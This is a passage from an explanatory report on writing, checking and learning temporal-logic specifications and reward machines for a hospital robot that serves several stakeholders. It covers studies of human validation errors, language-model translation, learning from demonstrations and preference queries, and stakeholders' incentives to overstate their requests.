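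Participants could answer that every plan allowed by the specification would win, that some allowed plan could lose, or that no plan could satisfy the specification. They saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees.

On average, participants answered 45 per cent correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33 per cent, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent, because half of the specifications were valid.

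Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly but usually misjudged those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An infection-control officer who checked her formula this way would imagine a robot that disinfects itself, confirm that the formula allows this, and approve it even though it also allows breaches.

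People who were familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. A hospital therefore can't use an expert's confidence to decide which formulas need rechecking.

Neither the format nor the complexity of a specification significantly affected accuracy. Participants preferred the English text but did no better with it, which suggests that unfamiliar symbols are not the main obstacle. The specifications were all fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols, so the result provides little evidence about much longer ones.

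Siu and colleagues also searched for papers published between 2012 and 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable, explainable or transparent. They found 25 that claimed people can interpret formal specifications. None had tested the claim on anyone other than the authors.

### Attempts to improve accuracy

Since people tend to stop at the first good trace, one remedy is to make them produce traces before they answer. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this with 55 participants and a simpler game in a follow-up paper, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*. Participants in two of the groups had to draw three winning paths that satisfied a specification before calling it valid, or one losing path that satisfied it before calling it invalid. In one of these groups, the software rejected any path that broke the specification.

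| Group | Correct answers (%) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62 | 20 |
| Drawing without feedback | 66 | 36 |
| Drawing with feedback | 67 | 40 |

Drawing took about twice as long, and accuracy did not differ significantly. With about 15 people per group after exclusions, the results are compatible with anything from a small loss in accuracy to a gain of about 15 points. The scores also can't be compared with the earlier 45 per cent, because participants now chose between two answers instead of three.

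The task itself had a weakness, because one losing path proves that a specification is invalid, but three winning paths don't prove that it is valid. When a specification was invalid, people who answered incorrectly were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it, apparently because they had found winning paths and wrongly concluded that the specification was valid. One participant used a better strategy, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for losing paths, or having software show them these paths.

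Another approach is to correct people's misconceptions directly. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, built a free online tutor around the catalogue. It alters a correct formula according to a known misconception, for instance by removing an "always". The altered formula becomes a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, so picking it suggests that the user holds that misconception. The tutor then asks more questions about it, and after five wrong answers it explains the most likely misunderstanding.

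By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23 per cent wrong. A missing or added "always" was again the most common problem. One of the tutor's rules for generating wrong answers can't work as printed, because it represents the weak until by changing α U β into (α U β) ∧ F β, which has the same meaning. Prasad and colleagues do not measure whether users learn. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), a later presentation, analyses whether users' accuracy rises as they answer more questions, but does not compare the tutor with other ways of studying.

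The most promising results come from PICK, a tool that doesn't require people to read or write formulas (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026, *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*). It starts with several candidate formulas and shows the user traces on which they differ. If the user accepts a trace, candidates that allow it get a vote in favour and the others get a vote against. If the user rejects a trace, candidates that allow it get a vote against. PICK eliminates a candidate after two votes against and selects the last one left if it has at least one vote in favour.

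Suppose the nurse asks for medicine before laundry, and the candidate formulas are (¬l) U m, (¬l) W m and F(m ∧ F l). The session could go as follows.

| Round | Trace | Nurse's answer | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medicine, then no laundry | Accept | F(m ∧ F l) |
| 1 | Laundry, medicine, laundry | Reject | F(m ∧ F l), now eliminated |
| 2 | Medicine, laundry | Accept | None |
| 2 | Charging all shift | Reject | (¬l) W m |
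| 3 | Medicine, ward visit, laundry | Accept | None |
| 3 | Ward visits all shift | Reject | (¬l) W m, now eliminated |

The nurse ends up with the right formula, (¬l) U m, without reading any logic. She also has to decide whether a shift with no medicine is acceptable, which her original request left open.

Prasad and colleagues report that PICK significantly improved accuracy for two other formal languages and let novices match trained participants on LTL. In the LTL study they describe in the 2026 presentation, people with essentially no knowledge of the logic needed a median of 8 judgments to choose among three candidates and 13 to choose among nine. The candidates came from answers people had given in the earlier studies of misconceptions.

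The method depends on having the right formula among the candidates. If the nurse's list had contained only (¬l) W m and F(m ∧ F l), the first round above would have eliminated the second formula and selected the first. She would not have seen the shift spent charging, or learned that the selected formula allows it. Other software can infer a formula from a person's judgments of traces without a short list of candidates, as in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026).

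### Several people checking one specification

The chance that at least one formula is wrong rises quickly with the number of stakeholders. If three people each had the 21 per cent error rate of the best group of students, and their errors were independent, all three formulas would be correct only 49 per cent of the time. With the beginners' error rate of 63 per cent, all three would be correct 5 per cent of the time.

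One person's mistake can also change the outcome for everyone. Suppose the officer makes the most common error and writes i → (¬w W d) without the "always". The robot starts its shift outside the isolation room, so every trace satisfies her formula, and its satisfaction probability is 1 under every policy.

| Policy | Nurse | Officer, as written | Manager | Sum | Officer, as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
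| A | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.20 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.45 | 0.30 |

With equal weights, the hospital would have chosen A if the officer's formula had been correct. Instead, it chooses C, the worst of the three for infection control, and records the officer as perfectly satisfied. The hospital should therefore check any formula that has a probability of exactly 1 under every policy.

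A formula that can never be true causes a different failure. Two people at the symposium or in the British classes tried to describe an alternating light with a formula of the form G(c ∧ X ¬c), which requires c to be both true and false at the second step. If the manager submitted this formula, the probability of satisfying it would be 0 under every policy. Max-min would then rank all policies equally, and joining the formulas with "and" would give every policy a score of 0.

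Even if all the formulas are correct, each stakeholder has to check what the combination means for them. The officer's formula rules out every breach, but under policy A the robot breaks her rule in one shift out of ten, because the hospital compromised on her objective to better meet other people's. She can't discover this from her own formula, because it also depends on the other formulas, the aggregation rule and the probabilities in the model of the hospital.

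None of these studies tested whether people can do this second kind of check. In the validation experiments, each participant compared one specification with one goal, and the goal was the same for everyone. The hospital's officer would have to work out when the robot will sacrifice her wish, and whether she can accept that. The bias towards approving specifications suggests she may miss problems, but nobody has measured how often.

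Showing people traces might help here too. Software could run the chosen policy and show each stakeholder the shifts in which their own wish is not met. Siu and colleagues recommend presenting specifications together with example traces, though they have a single user in mind. PICK would need more care, because when it eliminates every candidate, it warns the user that the candidates were wrong or that the user's answers were inconsistent. If the nurse and the officer judged traces together, an ordinary disagreement could produce the same warning. The hospital should therefore settle each person's formula separately before asking anyone to judge the combined behaviour.

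## Getting specifications by translation, demonstration and comparison

People make so many mistakes with temporal logic that researchers have looked for ways to get a formula or reward machine without asking anyone to write one. A language model can translate a plain-language request into a specification. Other software infers a formula from demonstrations of the task, or builds a reward machine from a person's answers about which of two traces is better.

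### Translating plain language

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six language models 15 requirements from software documents. They included two worked examples in the prompt and asked for a formula with a short explanation. They collected five independent answers from each model for each requirement, 450 in all, and judged by hand whether each formula captured the requirement's meaning.

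On a single attempt, the best model, GPT 5.2, was right 83 per cent of the time and the worst, GPT 5-mini, 63 per cent. Given five attempts, every model found a correct formula for 87 to 93 per cent of the requirements. The extra attempts help only if someone can pick out the right formula, and the PICK tool's trace questions are meant to help with this. If those questions always identified a correct formula when there was one, GPT 5.2's accuracy would rise from 83 to 93 per cent. Assuming independent errors, the chance of getting all three formulas right for three people would rise from about 57 to 80 per cent.

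The most common error was to leave out part of the requirement. Models also mishandled exceptions. Four of the six got a requirement that allowed a manual override except under certain conditions wrong in all five attempts. A similar request in the hospital would be "the robot may handle laundry except during visiting hours". If v means visiting hours, the right formula is G(v → ¬l). A plausible but wrong translation is G(¬v → l), which would require the robot to handle laundry at every step outside visiting hours and wouldn't restrict laundry during them.

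Agreement between attempts is a poor test of correctness. GPT 5.2's formulas matched in only 37 per cent of pairs of attempts, partly because it wrote the same condition in different ways. Most models repeated the mistake about the override from one attempt to the next.

### Matching a reference formula and matching a wish

Judging formulas by hand is slow, so larger tests compare each answer with a reference formula. Software can check whether two formulas are equivalent, meaning they are true of exactly the same traces. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) built such a test from random formulas. Fixed rules turned each formula into stilted English, and three language models reworded the result, giving 5,900 pairs of sentence and formula.

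The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, matched the reference in 68 per cent of cases, or 69 per cent with a few examples in the prompt. The other four models scored between 45 and 67 per cent. Accuracy fell as the formula's automaton grew, even after Bayat and colleagues accounted for sentence length. The random formulas had up to 80 operators and propositions, so the hospital's short ones should be easier. Stronger models have also appeared since both studies.

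Connecting a formula to a particular environment is harder still. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English and Walker, 2025) found that translation systems had near-perfect scores on existing tests but struggled with this step. When Bayat and colleagues replaced abstract placeholders with coloured regions for a robot to visit, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell to 48 per cent. The later steps were much more reliable, and the planning software found a working controller for 97 per cent of the correctly translated requests it could handle.

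A reference formula is useful only if it means the same as its sentence. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the sentences that no model had translated correctly, and rewrote 29 per cent of all the reworded sentences. The models' average accuracy then rose by about ten percentage points. The review skipped any sentence for which at least one model had matched the reference formula, so it could not find errors that had raised the scores.

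A formula can match the reference exactly and still not be what the person wanted. Suppose the nurse asks for "medicine before laundry" and the reference is (¬l) W m. A model that returns this formula is marked correct, even though the formula lets the robot spend the whole shift on its charger, which she would reject. If the model instead returns (¬l) U m, which gives her what she wants, it is marked wrong. Newcomb and Ochoa's judgments come closer to testing whether a formula is what someone wanted, although they too had only the written requirement and not its author.

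In Bayat and colleagues' system, the user has to confirm an English translation of each formula before the planner uses the formula. Fixed rules produce the translation, and a language model adds an explanation to help the user interpret it. But the user still has to understand a sentence built around "until", and in the earlier validation experiments people did no better with English versions than with formulas. Bayat and colleagues leave studying the effect of this check to future work.

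Smaller models, which can run on a hospital's own computers, benefit from simple aids. *LTLGuard* (2026) restricts a model's output to valid syntax and adds relevant examples to the prompt. The gains were largest for the models with the least knowledge of LTL.

### Translating into reward machines

Language models can also write reward machines. In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) tested this on 12 tasks, such as picking up six objects, first the red ones, then the blue ones, then the green ones. The model first lists the propositions that all the tasks need and then writes a machine for each task. In 114 of 120 attempts, the machine was equivalent to an expert's. The other six were malformed, which software can usually detect. When the experts supplied the propositions, all 120 attempts succeeded. The scores are higher than those for formulas mainly because 12 short, clearly worded tasks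 are much easier than hundreds of random formulas.

In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) have one model write the machine and the labelling code and a second model criticise both, and a person can also intervene. They used another language model to score the machines for 1,000 tasks. These scores are weak evidence, because that model may misread a task in the same way as the model that wrote the machine. Their training results are more convincing. In a game modelled on Minecraft, an agent with a generated machine consistently mined a diamond, while an agent without one made little progress. The game recorded the diamond, so this result didn't depend on the generated machine being right.

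An agent with a correct machine can still fail if the labels are wrong. In Parac and Ardon's experiments, a model used images to predict which propositions were true. On a task that required closing a drawer and a window and then locking both, agents succeeded in 53 per cent of trials, compared with 97 per cent when they had the true labels, because the model's predictions about whether the drawer and window were closed were often wrong. These agents trained on the experts' machines, so the result doesn't include translation errors.

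To limit the damage, the agent keeps a probability for each machine state. Suppose one step in ten has a delivery, and the hospital's detector reports a delivery in 95 per cent of those steps and in 5 per cent of the others. A report is then right with probability 0.095/(0.095 + 0.045) ≈ 0.68, so the agent gives the nurse's Delivered state that probability and waits for more evidence.

### Inferring a formula from demonstrations

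The nurse could also show the robot what she wants by steering it through a shift. Suppose she makes it charge, deliver medicine and then collect laundry. This trace satisfies both formulas in the table.

| Formula | Charge, medicine, laundry | Medicine, laundry, charge |
|---|---|---|
| (¬l) U m | true | true |
| ((¬m) U c) ∧ ((¬l) U m) | true | false |

The first formula requires medicine before laundry, and the second also requires a charge before the medicine. The nurse may have charged the robot first only because its battery was low. Repeating the same demonstration can't show which formula is right, but asking her can. If she says she would accept a shift with medicine, then laundry, then a charge, the second formula is wrong.

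Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, give each candidate formula a prior probability and update it with each demonstration. The formulas combine conditions that must always hold, subtasks that must eventually happen, and ordering rules with the same shape as the nurse's formula. A formula with N clauses has a likelihood proportional to 2ᴺ if the demonstration satisfies it, and a very small likelihood, ε, if not. When two formulas both fit the demonstrations, the stricter one, with more clauses, therefore gains probability relative to the other. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), which uses the same model, calls this the size principle.

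In the nurse's case, the size principle favours the accidental rule. The method adds a clause for every ordered pair of subtasks, so "charge, then medicine, then laundry" has three ordering clauses, while "medicine before laundry" has one. Each demonstration that fits both rules multiplies the odds in favour of the stricter one by 2³/2¹ = 4. One of the paper's priors gives an even chance of a break in the order after each subtask, which puts the looser rule ahead by 2 to 1 at the start. After one demonstration the stricter rule leads by 2 to 1, and after three by 32 to 1. A single demonstration with the medicine first would reverse this, so a demonstrator should deliberately vary whatever doesn't matter.

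Shah and colleagues report that the inferred specifications were more than 90 per cent similar to the true ones in a synthetic task and in setting a dinner table. However, the method needs the propositions in advance, and its formulas can't express every wish. The officer's rule resets after each visit to the isolation room, so the formulas can express it only if someone builds it into a proposition.

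*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017) measures fit differently, by comparing how often the demonstrator satisfies a candidate specification with how often random actions would. The demonstrations therefore give little support to a rule such as "stay inside the building", which a robot moving at random would also satisfy.

### Acting before the formula is certain

The inference gives every formula a probability, so the robot can take all of them into account instead of only the most likely one. It can choose the policy with the highest average satisfaction probability, weighting each formula by its chance of being right.

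Suppose that after one demonstration the stricter rule has probability 2/3 and the looser rule 1/3. A policy that charges first satisfies both rules in 70 per cent of shifts. A policy that goes straight to the medicine satisfies the looser rule in 95 per cent of shifts but never the stricter one. The probability-weighted averages are 0.70 and about 0.32, so the robot should charge first.

If the robot can ask the nurse about the second trace before it starts, it will switch to the direct route when she accepts that trace. Its expected result rises to 2/3 × 0.70 + 1/3 × 0.95 ≈ 0.78. Asking is worthwhile if the gain of 0.08 outweighs the nurse's time.

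This average has the same form as the weighted sum over stakeholders, but its weights measure how likely each formula is to be right rather than how much each person's wishes should count. An agent that serves several people needs both sets of weights.

### Learning a reward machine from comparisons

*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023; first titled *Learning Reward Machines through Preference Queries over Sequences*) starts without a list of candidates. It adapts L*, a classic algorithm that learns an automaton through membership queries, which request the value of one sequence, and equivalence queries, which check whether a proposed machine is right and request a counterexample if it isn't. The adapted algorithm, REMAP, replaces membership queries with preference queries about which of two sequences is better or whether they are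 equal.

Suppose the nurse wants a reward of 1 for the first delivery of medicine and 0 at every other step. Let m be a step with a delivery and o any other step. The value of a sequence is the reward at its last step. The paper's example, with the letters changed, is then as follows.

1. REMAP asks the nurse to compare the empty sequence, o and m. The first two are equal and m is better, so there are two unknown values, x and y, with y > x.
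2. Because m differs from the empty sequence, it becomes a second state. REMAP asks about mo and mm, and the nurse ranks both equal to the empty sequence.
3. A constraint solver finds numbers that fit, x = 0 and y = 1, and REMAP proposes a machine with two states. In this machine, any step after a delivery leads back to the start.
4. The nurse rejects the machine with the counterexample mom. The machine gives the second delivery a reward of 1, and she says that it should be 0.
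5. The sequence mo had looked the same as the empty sequence, but adding m to each gives different values. REMAP therefore adds "followed by m" as a test for every sequence. This separates three states: no delivery yet, a delivery at this step, and a delivery earlier. The new machine is correct.

For a machine with n states and k possible rewards, REMAP needs at most n + k − 1 equivalence queries. In this example the limit is 4, and REMAP used 2. In simulated tasks, it made about 0.21 × N ln N preference queries, where N is the number of different sequences it has to rank. For 1,000 sequences, that is about 1,460 preference queries, while L* would need 1,000 membership queries. In the worst case, N grows in proportion to n² and to the length of the longest counterexample.

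N also depends heavily on the vocabulary, because REMAP has to rank at least one sequence for every combination of state and input, plus the empty sequence. The hospital's six propositions give 2⁶ = 64 possible inputs, so the three-state automaton for the nurse's formula requires at least 193 sequences and 192 comparisons. If the hospital already knows that she cares only about medicine and laundry, there are 4 inputs, and the minimum falls to 13 sequences and 12 comparisons. PICK can need fewer answers, but only because it starts from a list of candidates.

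Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 tasks with a program as the teacher. The program had access to the right machine and always gave consistent answers. With exact equivalence queries, REMAP is guaranteed to find the right machine.

A nurse would have a harder job than the program. She can't easily inspect a whole machine, so she would have to check random sample traces. She would need to check at least 74 traces for the first proposed machine, and more for each later one, to be 95 per cent sure that the final machine is wrong on at most 5 per cent of traces. When she finds an error, she has to supply the correct reward, so she still has to give some numbers as well as comparisons. She also has to judge each sequence by its last step, so she has to rank m above mo although the patient has the medicine in both.

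The nurse's mistakes would also matter, because an answer of "equal" merges two values permanently, and Hsiung and colleagues leave the handling of inconsistent answers to future work. If she got 2 per cent of comparisons wrong, she would have about a 2 per cent chance of answering 192 without an error.

### Collecting specifications from several people

Newcomb and Ochoa, Bayat and colleagues, Parac and Ardon, and Hsiung and colleagues all evaluate one requirement, task or teacher at a time. None of them tests whether specifications from several people work together.

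Stakeholders first need a common vocabulary of events. Parac and Ardon's method helps by deriving one set of propositions from all the task descriptions. But if the nurse and the pharmacist both ask for a "delivery", and one means that the drawer was opened while the other means that the wristband was scanned, the model may merge the two events into one proposition.

Translating each request separately carries the opposite risk. Newcomb and Ochoa found that models often created separate propositions for an event and its opposite, such as a successful and an unsuccessful connection. If one person's formula uses "room empty" and another's uses "room occupied", a planner that treats these as independent has to plan for states where the room is both empty and occupied. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest supplying the propositions in advance, though this means more work for the developer.

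One person's demonstration can reflect several people's wishes. A nurse who steers the robot through a shift will probably follow the officer's rules as well as her own preferences. If the software attributes everything she does to her own preferences, and the officer also submits the rules, a weighted sum of the two people's objectives counts the rules twice.

Group comparisons can be misleading in another way. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that preferences could come from a whole population, for instance by ranking drivers' responses to debris on the road by how common they are. This always gives a complete ranking, though it ignores what the minority would prefer. Majority votes between pairs may not give a ranking, because they can form a cycle. Suppose the hospital's stakeholders vote on three traces, and a majority prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third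 to the first. REMAP sorts sequences by picking one at random and comparing the others with it. If it picks the first trace, it finds the third better and the second worse, so it ranks the third top and never compares the second with the third. If it picks the second trace, the first comes top, and if it picks the third, the second does, so the random choice determines which trace the group appears to prefer.

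### Asking for weights, priorities and slack

Even with correct formulas, the hospital still needs an aggregation rule, which the specification languages described earlier don't supply. Adalat and Belardinelli expect the designer to provide a number for each formula, and Li and colleagues expect the order of priority to be known.

One way to find weights is to ask whoever is responsible, such as the hospital's director, to choose between policies. Suppose the nurse and the officer each have a weight of 1. If the director prefers policy B to A, the manager's weight must be above 1.2, because the manager gains 0.5 while the other two lose 0.3 each. Suppose the director also prefers C to B, although only the nurse gains from that change. The nurse gains 0.35, the officer loses 0.3 and the manager loses 0.1, so the manager's weight must be below 0.5. No weight fits both answers. Either the director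 made a mistake, or the nurse and the officer should not have equal weights. A third question could help show which.

The hospital has to ask similar questions about priorities. An answer such as "medicine comes before charging" doesn't show whether the director would give up any amount of charging for a tiny improvement in deliveries. The hospital has to ask about a specific exchange, such as whether the director would accept 400 fewer second charges for one more delivery in 1,000 shifts.

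The choice of policy changes at only a few values of slack. The nurse's probability is 0.95 under C, 0.90 under A and 0.60 under B. With a slack below 0.05 she keeps C, and with a slack between 0.05 and 0.35 the officer can choose A. The hospital could therefore ask her whether five more failures in 100 shifts are acceptable if the officer's rule holds in sixty more. She has a reason to say no even if she finds this acceptable, because admitting to any slack can only lower her own probability.

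### The incentive to overstate

A weighted sum gives people a similar reason to exaggerate. If they report how much they care as a number, they can report a larger one. Satisfaction probabilities prevent this, but people can still ask for more than they need.

Suppose the robot serves only the nurse and the manager, weights them equally, and has a new battery that needs only one charge per shift. The manager can still ask for two. The nurse wants the medicine to arrive during the shift, but she can add a deadline that she doesn't need. The first table shows the probabilities under three policies.

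| Policy | Medicine | Medicine by the deadline | One charge | Two charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| R | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The second shows the sums that the robot would calculate from what the two people ask for.

| Policy | Both honest | Only the manager overstates | Both overstate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
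| Q | 1.45 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| R | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

If both are honest, the robot follows P. If the manager asks for two charges instead, the robot follows Q, which raises the chance of the one necessary charge from 0.90 to 0.95 and cuts the nurse's chance from 0.90 to 0.50. The nurse can respond by asking for the deadline. The robot then follows R, which raises her chance to 0.60. Each person now has a 0.60 chance of getting what they really want, compared with 0.90 if both had been honest.

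Learning the formulas from traces doesn't remove the incentive, because the manager can reject every trace that has only one charge. The hospital also can't expect to find a rule that always rewards honesty. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if people may rank three or more options in any way, and any option can win, every rule without randomness either follows one person's ranking alone or sometimes rewards a false report.

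The hospital can still check some requests against evidence. Battery records would show whether one charge lasts a shift, and medical guidelines might show whether a dose has a deadline. But the choice of weights may depend on how much a delay bothers the nurse, which is much harder to check.
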